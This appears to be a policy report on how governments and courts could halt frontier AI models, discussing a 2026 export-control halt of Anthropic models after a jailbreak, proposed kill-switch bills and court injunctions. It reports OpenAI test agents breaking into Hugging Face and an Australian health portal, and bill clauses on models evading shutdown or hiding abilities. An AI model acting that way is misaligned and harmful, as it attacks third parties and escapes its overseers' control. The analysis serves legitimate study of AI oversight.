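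The administration described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Other officials emphasized Anthropic's attitude, and one source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

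The published evidence on the specific technique favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company or from people it showed the report to. The NSA's assessment isn't public. It is also unclear which danger the halt was meant to end. Lutnick wrote of foreign military intelligence, while an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Better safeguards against jailbreaks would do little for those defenses. Without a stated reason, a developer can't know what it has to fix before it may restart.

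### Was Anthropic singled out?

The order covered only Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no clear reason for treating Anthropic differently from other developers and suggested the department could end the speculation by publishing its concerns.

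The administration replied that no other model was as capable. An official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government too. Sacks and a White House official said that the Pentagon dispute was not a factor. Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

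OpenAI's case partly supports the administration. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. But that request came before a general release, whereas Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline after one. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios about Anthropic, and feelings like that probably affected how patient officials were. A stop that depends on one department's discretion can be very fast, but a developer on bad terms with the government will suspect punishment even when the danger is real.

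The June order may also make the next halt quicker. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", so another developer might comply after the first phone call.

### Eighteen days to switch back on

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The first talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its changes not good enough. Anthropic then made further changes.

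On June 26, Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Amazon's cloud that day.

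The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for its research. By September, Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic", as quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

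Restoring Fable 5 took roughly 90 times as long as switching it off. One party can halt a model alone, but several agencies had to agree that Fable 5 was safe before it could restart. Developers that expect such a wait have a strong reason to argue before they stop, as Amodei did.

### What kept running

The halt covered two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. In April, Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview, an earlier version of its most powerful model, and some of the roughly 200 organizations with access could still use it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

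The letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. They regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and to Fable 5 only when the controls ended. American staff faced no such ban and almost certainly kept running the models, since Anthropic was testing new safeguards and showing government specialists how the models behaved under stress. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign researchers might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

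Training probably continued as well. Anthropic's June 12 statement covers access to the two models and mentions no pause in training. The company trained its new classifier during the suspension, but a classifier is a small system, so this is weak evidence that larger runs continued. Export controls are also a poor tool for stopping a training run. They apply when a model or its technology reaches a foreigner, so a developer could keep training a new model in a US data center as long as only citizens and permanent residents worked on it.

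## What emergency powers do regulators have or want?

No law in the United States or the European Union yet gives regulators a power designed to stop a frontier model within hours. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but that would probably take weeks. A US president would have to stretch statutes meant for wars and foreign threats, much as the Commerce Department stretched export rules in June. Bills before Congress would create a faster power, but officials could use it only after someone told them about the emergency.

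### What the European Commission can order

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before such a request, the Commission's AI Office usually asks the developer for documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can test the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a test by alerting the office to a specific risk. The office may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

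The act sets no minimum time for any of this, and the dialogue is optional. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. The text would therefore allow the Commission to ask for a withdrawal within a day. It would more likely gather evidence first, because a developer that disagreed could challenge the request.

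A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with steady sales, 3% is about 11 days' revenue. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The Commission cannot switch off the servers, many of which are in the United States.

The act is also about products on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model is released, so Article 93 is a poor tool for stopping a training run. The act probably wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

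National authorities in the EU have a separate power over AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. If a system is dangerous, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the product. The full three weeks is reasonable for a faulty recruitment tool but far too long for an agent that is hacking hospitals.

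### Statutes a US president might stretch

The U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President* allows the president to declare a national emergency by proclamation, which must go to Congress immediately. A president could sign one within minutes, and it lasts a year unless ended or renewed. But the declaration only lets the president use powers in other statutes, which Congress wrote for other emergencies.

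| Statute | What it might stop | What must happen first | Maximum penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | 20 years in prison |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A "facility or station for wire communication" | The president proclaims a war or the threat of one | One year in prison, or 20 years if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
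| Defense Production Act | Work that competes with government orders for the same capacity | The government finds that national defense needs the capacity | One year in prison |

The first of these acts suits foreign software best. In June 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from the US market. New sales had to stop after 30 days and updates after about 100. Officials could use the same rules against a Chinese chatbot. To use them against a Californian developer, they would have to argue that the danger came mainly from abroad, and the order might cover only the developer's foreign customers.

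The president could in principle use Section 706 of the Communications Act to close a data center or its network connections, but would first have to proclaim a threat of war, an alarming step to take over a misbehaving agent. Lawyers would also dispute whether a data center is a communications facility.

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Officials could demand so much computing capacity from a cloud company that a developer had to abandon its training run. The order would go to the company that controls the machines, but this would be a strange way to use the act, and the fine for disobeying is at most $10,000.

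The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives within hours, but they bind only civilian federal agencies. CISA could order those agencies to stop using a model, but could not use a directive to stop anyone else.

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for government testing of advanced models' hacking abilities before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that participation is expressly voluntary and that the order creates no licensing system. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight. By October, the administration had another, unpublished framework, which Conner (2026)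 called a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Such an arrangement can work quickly while developers want to stay on good terms with the White House, but it gives the government no order to enforce if one of them stops cooperating.

### China's rules

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that providers whose models could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

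China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents at chatbot providers into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend real-time automated monitoring and describe what to do before, during and after an emergency. The guidelines aren't binding. Zhang and colleagues find that the existing rules mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

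For a larger emergency, the Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area. A Chinese company would probably obey a phone call from an official without asking which law applied, so China may be able to halt a domestic model faster than any Western government. There seems to be no public case showing how long this takes.

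### How long national blocks of chatbots took

Several countries have blocked a chatbot, usually over privacy or illegal images. These cases show how fast a regulator can act when it already has a clear power and a public complaint.

| Service and country | Count starts | Restriction begins | Days | Service returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | March 20, 2023: a bug exposes users' data | March 31, 2023 | 11 | April 28, 2023 |
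| DeepSeek, Italy | January 28, 2025: regulator sends questions | January 30, 2025 | 2 | No date set in the order |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | January 31, 2025: regulator sends questions | February 15, 2025 | 15 | April 28, 2025 |
| Grok, Malaysia | January 3, 2026: regulator sends first notice | January 11, 2026 | 8 | January 23, 2026 |

The table doesn't rank the regulators because the starting points differ. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on March 30, 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian visitors the next day. The authority relied on EU privacy law, which allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of OpenAI's turnover for defying the order. Two years later, the same authority gave the Chinese company DeepSeek 20 days to answer its questions, but issued its order after two days because DeepSeek replied that European law didn't apply to it.

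South Korea's regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. After users flooded X with sexualized images of real people, Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia did the same a day later. People in both countries could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

Each of these orders stopped most people in one country from using a model, but the model kept running for everybody else. That may be enough when the harm comes from what a chatbot tells local users, but a block in one country does very little against an agent that is attacking computer networks.

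### The two emergency powers proposed in July

In July 2026, members of the US House introduced two bills that would let an official order a halt. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, mostly concerns transparency and outside audits. But section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's internal use or deployment (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give a narrower power to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers to keep a working off switch.

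| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| What it can stop | Training, internal use and deployment | Deployment and possibly internal use, but not training |
| What must happen first | An imminent catastrophic risk, with preliminary evidence enough for a provisional order | An incident such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
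| How fast it takes effect | By the deadline in the order, without prior notice if the risk leaves no time | By order of the secretary, and an appeal doesn't pause it |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No limit given |
| What defiance costs | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | Up to $20 million a day |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model help someone build a weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The risk is "imminent"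 if it is present or impending, so the secretary could act before anyone is hurt.

The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first but sets a lower threshold. The incidents listed in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) include deaths, damage, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown. The bill generally covers models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop, and it applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such models. A company could appeal within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to decide. The department would also have to verify that the company had obeyed, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't require.

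The highest daily fine in the Kill Switch Act is a fifth of the roughly $100 million a day that Anthropic will soon be paying to SpaceX alone. A developer that expected to gain a lasting lead could afford to pay the fines for a few weeks. Executives would probably take the threat of prison in the FRONTIER Act more seriously.

### Would these powers have worked in June and July?

Neither bill fits the two events of 2026 very well. For most of July's halt time, nobody in government or at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. By the time an official could have signed an order, OpenAI itself had begun stopping the test.

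Lawyers could also have argued over whether the bills applied. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. A court might well decide that an attack on an outside company isn't part of a test, but that question would be better settled before an emergency. The agents' conduct would have counted under the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary of Commerce would also have needed reason to foresee 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far more than the attack is known to have caused.

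In June, the government feared that someone might misuse Anthropic's Fable 5. The Kill Switch Act would have given the government no power to act, because no harm had yet occurred. The FRONTIER Act might have, if officials could show that the model gave real help in building a dangerous cyberweapon. Anthropic objected that rival models could find the same flaws. That wouldn't have been a complete defense, because the bill excuses only information available from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic's other objection, that the flaws were minor and already known, would have been much stronger.

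In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Newer bills in Congress

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. The July version would have overridden several state AI safety laws, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws alone. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would also have overridden several such laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals that also leave stronger state laws alone. All three would let the government block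 dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government wouldn't have to act quickly to prevent a release, because the model would stay off until it was approved. A slow decision would cost the developer money but wouldn't prolong a danger to the public. This advantage disappears once the model is in use, and requiring approval before release doesn't stop an agent from escaping during training.

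The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, or the computing and other resources used to develop them.

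Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the secretary could order a halt that winter, but evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. In the meantime, the government would rely on the companies for most of its information. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

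Anthropic is lobbying too, and has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. The criticism is awkward for Anthropic, which said in June that it supported a government power to block unsafe models, though it also asked for a fair and transparent process.

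### California and Britain

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety in September 2026. The order asks a panel of experts to develop new safety measures, though news reports described it as a plan for a kill switch (Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). It gives no state official the power to stop a model. Such a power would be useful in California because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there.

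In May, British members of Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, the amendment would let ministers make regulations for ordering the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems running in one, as a last resort. The order would go directly to the data center's operator, so it could work even if the AI developer refused to cooperate. It could also stop a training run, provided the run was in Britain.

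The British government rejected the idea in September. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from a remark that superintelligent systems "created in the US" would overwhelm Britain anyway. The objection is partly right, because most frontier training takes place in the United States, where a British order couldn't reach it. But Britain could still want to stop copies running on its own territory. As introduced in 2025, the bill already let ministers give national security directions to the companies it covers, including large data centers. It is uncertain whether a minister could use that power to shut down an AI model.

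### How officials would find out

An official can't order a halt without knowing about the danger, and for now the developer usually has to report it. The table below shows when reports would have been due if each rule's deadline had started with OpenAI's security alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Not all of these rules would have applied to the incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
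| China: serious cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | July 19 |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | July 20 |
| EU code of practice: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | July 21 |
| New York, from January 2027: safety incidents | 72 hours | July 22 |
| EU code of practice: serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | July 24 |
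| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days | August 3 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | 15 days | August 3 |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhang and colleagues point out that reporting an incident under the code isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

Most of these reporting periods are longer than the attack. Hugging Face needed 57 hours and 36 minutes to end the agents' activity after they first obtained its data. If OpenAI had known immediately and taken the full 72 hours, its report would have arrived 14 hours after the attack ended. But OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19, so even a report due within 24 hours of discovery would have come more than nine days after the first leak. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, sooner than several of these rules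 would have required, so stricter deadlines would have changed little.

Another gap in California's definition is that a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident. That seems better, since officials would want to stop an escaped agent before it hurts anyone.

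In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, at least 63 days later. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

A reporting deadline might have shortened the delay, depending on when OpenAI realized what its agent had done. The rule would also have to require a report to the right government. Laws in California and New York each require developers to notify that state, so a foreign victim might still hear nothing. If an agent attacks computers in several countries, the company needs a list, prepared in advance, of whom to call in each one.

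*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025) examines these weaknesses. It divides the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. It finds that governments and developers lack a shared definition of loss of control, agreed warning signs and clear rules for escalation, and it recommends settling these before an incident. An agreed list of warning signs might have prevented mistakes like the one OpenAI's staff made in June, when they saw agents exchanging messages and let the test continue. The study came out the year before these incidents, and its advice on escalation now looks more urgent than raising fines.

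Officials could also learn about emergencies without waiting for the company's report. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be on site to test models before deployment, but to monitor a model's agents overnight they would also need access to the monitoring alerts and somebody on call. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those auditors are more likely to find weak procedures than an attack in progress.

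Employees may be able to warn the government faster. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for incident reports, open to developers and the public, so an engineer could report directly. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the July version for creating this channel without protecting the people who use it. An engineer who expects to lose their job for reporting will probably hesitate, and in an emergency the government would then find out later.

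### Should a government have the power to halt a model?

Supporters of a government power to halt training runs or deployments argue that developers can't be the only ones who decide. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" (ARI, 2026). The groups want the government to set binding safety standards. Developers may also hesitate, as Anthropic did in June until the formal order arrived.

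An order can also free other companies to act. With a binding order, CoreWeave could suspend OpenAI's service without breaching their contract, and rival cloud companies could act together with less fear of an antitrust lawsuit. A FRONTIER Act order would also bind anyone else taking part in the suspended work, which could well include cloud operators. In situation B, where the developer refuses, an order may be the quickest lawful way to stop the machines.

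Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain in Lawfare that the terms of a shutdown remain unclear. The two July bills would set different terms. One lets Commerce order a shutdown, covers training and allows action before any harm. The other relies on Homeland Security, does not cover training and requires an incident first. If Congress passed both unchanged, both departments could claim to be in charge, although the FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks unless another law expressly refers to it.

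Officials might also stop a model over a false alarm. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Given such opinion, an official may expect more blame for missing a danger than for shutting down a harmless model. The best protection is a short first order, such as a six-hour halt that lapses unless somebody renews it. That would give investigators time to look and be far less disruptive than a halt lasting weeks. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of 45 days, but an official under pressure has little reason to choose less.

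A mistaken halt could also harm people who depend on the model or share its data center. A-Team Insight warns that shutting down a whole building could interrupt trading, payment settlement and other unrelated services. It recommends stopping only the workload in question, revoking its credentials and freezing its queued tasks. This requires an up-to-date record of what runs where, which OpenAI didn't have in July. Without one, officials may have to choose between leaving the dangerous system on and switching off too much. The Kill Switch Act is meant to avoid that choice by requiring developers to be able to cut off single accounts and slow a model down as well as stop it.

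TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the bill in principle but told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that criminals could steal the switch, fake an order or demand a ransom. The danger is real, but under both bills an official would send an order and the developer's staff would carry it out after checking that it was genuine. That check might take ten minutes if both sides had prepared. Developers need their own off switches anyway, so a government power adds a risk of forged orders more than a new system to hack.

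Marlin makes two other points that are harder to answer. Stopping an agent doesn't remove the back doors it has already left in other people's networks, and no US order can stop criminals from running copies of foreign or publicly available models. He also calls detection "the real bottleneck", as the July incident suggests. These are good reasons not to rely on a government order alone, but they don't show that an order would be useless against a model in a known American data center.

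The most serious objection is that a government could use the power against a company it dislikes or a country it wants to pressure. The June order came while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, and some observers suspected the order was punishment. Foreign governments also seem wary. Politico cites a July Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

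The government has already halted a model without a statute designed for the purpose. Its June letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the threat and didn't specify what the company had to fix. An order under section 8 would have to state the facts behind it, the steps that would remove the risk and the conditions for lifting the order. A law like that could make misuse harder, provided officials couldn't go back to export controls when they failed to meet its requirements.

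The July text still gives companies little protection at the start. A company that objected to a provisional order would get a hearing before an officer chosen by the Commerce Secretary, but it couldn't ask a court to lift the order until a final one replaced it. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so its entire shutdown would have fallen within the first 45 days, without any judge reviewing the evidence.

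## How fast can a court stop a model, or stop a halt?

A US judge can order a company to switch off a model within hours of a request, but the party requesting the order needs evidence, which may take months to gather. Courts are usually slower to undo a government's order. In 2026, Anthropic waited 27 days for a judge to block the Pentagon's measures against it, and an appeals court later upheld a parallel measure. There seems to be no public case of a court stopping a frontier training run or a frontier model.

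### The quickest order a US judge can give

A temporary restraining order keeps a situation from getting worse until a judge can hold a proper hearing. Someone has to sue first, because US judges can't act on their own. The plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order serves the public interest.

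Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026), *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, lets a judge grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The plaintiff must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm will occur before the other side can respond. Its lawyer must also describe any attempts to notify the other side, or explain why notice should not be required. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same period. The other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees.

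The order binds a company, its staff and anyone actively working with them as soon as they know about it, so an email may be enough notice. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, with fines that grow daily or jail, though that normally takes another hearing. Rule 70 lets a court appoint someone else to carry out a required act at the disobedient party's expense. That could help if a developer's engineers refused to cancel a job, but the rule applies to judgments, so it probably fits a later injunction better than a 14-day order.

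A cloud company that only rents machines to the developer may not count as working with it, so a careful plaintiff would also sue the cloud company or ask the judge to order its help under the 1789 All Writs Act. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows a suspension if a court order expressly requires it, so the wording of the order matters.

The plaintiff usually has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. Idling 100,000 chips for 14 days would cost the developer about $114 million, at the $8.1 million a day estimated earlier. Few hospitals could provide security on that scale. The US government is exempt, and a judge can require very little from others. Lin (2026), the California judge who blocked the Pentagon's measures, set Anthropic's bond at $100.

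In England, a High Court judge is on duty around the clock and can grant an urgent injunction by phone, even before the applicant has filed a claim. An applicant who hasn't notified the other side of the application must disclose the facts that count against its case, and usually has to promise to compensate the other side if the order proves unjustified. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an English court could order its managers directly.

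### Court orders against criminal networks

The closest precedents are Microsoft's lawsuits against botnets. A botnet's operators usually send it instructions through a limited number of servers or internet domains. Microsoft identifies these and sues the unknown operators as "John Does", and a judge orders hosting companies or domain registries to cut off the servers or domains. The judge hears only Microsoft at first, because a warning would let the operators move to new ones.

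| Target | Before the order | Court order | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Months of investigation | February 22 | Most infected computers cut off from the operators about three days later |
| No-IP, 2014 | Investigation, then a week between lawsuit and order | June 26 | Microsoft takes over the domains on June 30 |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Analysis of about 61,000 malware samples | October 6 | 120 of 128 known servers disabled by October 18 |
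| X in Brazil, 2024 | Months of dispute, then a 24-hour ultimatum | August 30 | Many users lose access by early August 31 |

The judge in the Waledac case acted on the day Microsoft sued. Preparing the case took most of the time, which Microsoft had because the botnet had been sending spam for more than a year. In an emergency, the plaintiff would have to do the same work in a night.

TrickBot's operators tried to replace the servers they had lost. Microsoft first identified 69 servers, then found another 59 that the operators had added, and had almost all of these disabled too. An AI agent could also move to new servers, possibly faster. It would be harder to stop remotely because an agent with its own copy of the weights needs no outside instructions, whereas a botnet mostly sits idle without its command servers.

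The No-IP case shows the risk of hearing only one side. No-IP was a legitimate company, but criminals had abused its free domain service. When Microsoft took over 23 of its domains, a technical error also cut off ordinary customers. No-IP said millions were affected. Microsoft returned the domains within days and accepted in a settlement that No-IP hadn't knowingly taken part in the crimes. Microsoft might have prevented the outage by calling No-IP first.

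### Brazil's suspension of X

Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had spent months ordering X to block accounts that he said spread disinformation or threats. X refused some of the orders and closed its Brazilian office in August 2024. On the evening of August 28, the court gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil. X didn't, and on August 30 Moraes ordered X suspended nationwide.

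The telecom regulator passed the order on to more than 20,000 internet providers, and the largest started blocking X around midnight. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, refused at first but gave in on September 3. X was briefly available again on September 18, after it changed how its traffic reached Brazil. X officially returned on October 8, 39 days after the order, after it had paid its fines and named a representative.

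Moraes could move this fast partly because he was already overseeing investigations involving X and didn't need to wait for a plaintiff. The block also required no help from X. But it worked only inside Brazil, and X's servers kept running. A similar order against a chatbot would protect local users without halting the model.

### Could a court stop a rogue agent?

Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic, though slow, way to force a shutdown in the United States when private companies don't act voluntarily. A judge's order can compel an unwilling data-center operator, but it doesn't help when nobody can reach the operator. If an agent controls the operator's systems, somebody still has to get into the building.

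A federal lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who has suffered a concrete injury or faces an imminent one, so a researcher who fears that a training run will end in disaster probably can't sue. A hospital that an AI agent has hacked can seek an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although the developer might reply that it never intended its agent to break in. The federal government can also sue under some laws. In 2011, the Justice Department used laws against fraud and wiretapping to get a restraining order against the Coreflood botnet. The order let the department set up replacement servers that sent infected computers a command to stop running the malware.

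An attack is easier to prove than a danger that hasn't yet materialized. The victim of an attack has its own logs, and an expert can explain them to a judge. If a developer is training a dangerous model and refuses to stop (situation B), most of the evidence is inside the company. A plaintiff would need a whistleblower or an outside evaluator to provide it, and the developer's experts would dispute that person's account.

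The plaintiff must also know whom the judge should order to act. In the Brown paper's scenario of a hacking agent in a shared data center, a hospital would see only internet addresses, perhaps belonging to other hacked companies. Its lawyers could ask the judge to make internet providers reveal who was using those addresses, but each answer might take another day and lead to another provider. If the trail ended abroad, a US order might have no effect.

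Suppose instead that the hospital already knew which data center was involved. Its lawyers might need 12 hours to write the lawsuit and collect sworn statements, a judge might take six hours to decide, and the operator might need an hour to check the order and switch off the machines. These guesses add up to 19 hours. Hugging Face took less than 58 hours to remove OpenAI's agents from its systems, so a lawsuit could have helped only if the company had known almost immediately that the agents were OpenAI's, which it didn't learn until a week after the attack had ended.

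A court is probably a better route than the power grid, as the Brown paper argues, because judges have clear power to order a shutdown and operators are used to obeying them. But this route only suits an emergency that unfolds slowly and at a known location.

In May 2026, a Minnesota county court issued a restraining order against the construction of a data center development of more than 100 acres, as Batt (2026) reports in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in a court settlement to destroy algorithms it had built with children's data. Both cases are weak evidence of how a judge would treat a running model, because the construction was at an early stage and the algorithms were far from the frontier.

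### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

A developer can also ask a court to undo a government order. The main test so far is about who may use Anthropic's models, and the government never ordered the company to switch them off.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

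Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth issued two designations, each under a different law. The company challenged one before Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, and the other before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Hegseth makes the formal determination | 4 |
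| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California | 10 |
| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her | 27 |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the other designation | 40 |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic | 181 |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 | 210 |

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that Anthropic asked for a restraining order on the day it sued, and that the court scheduled a first conference for the next afternoon. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after the lawsuit. She delayed its effect by seven days so that the government could appeal, which brought the total wait from the announcement to 34 days.

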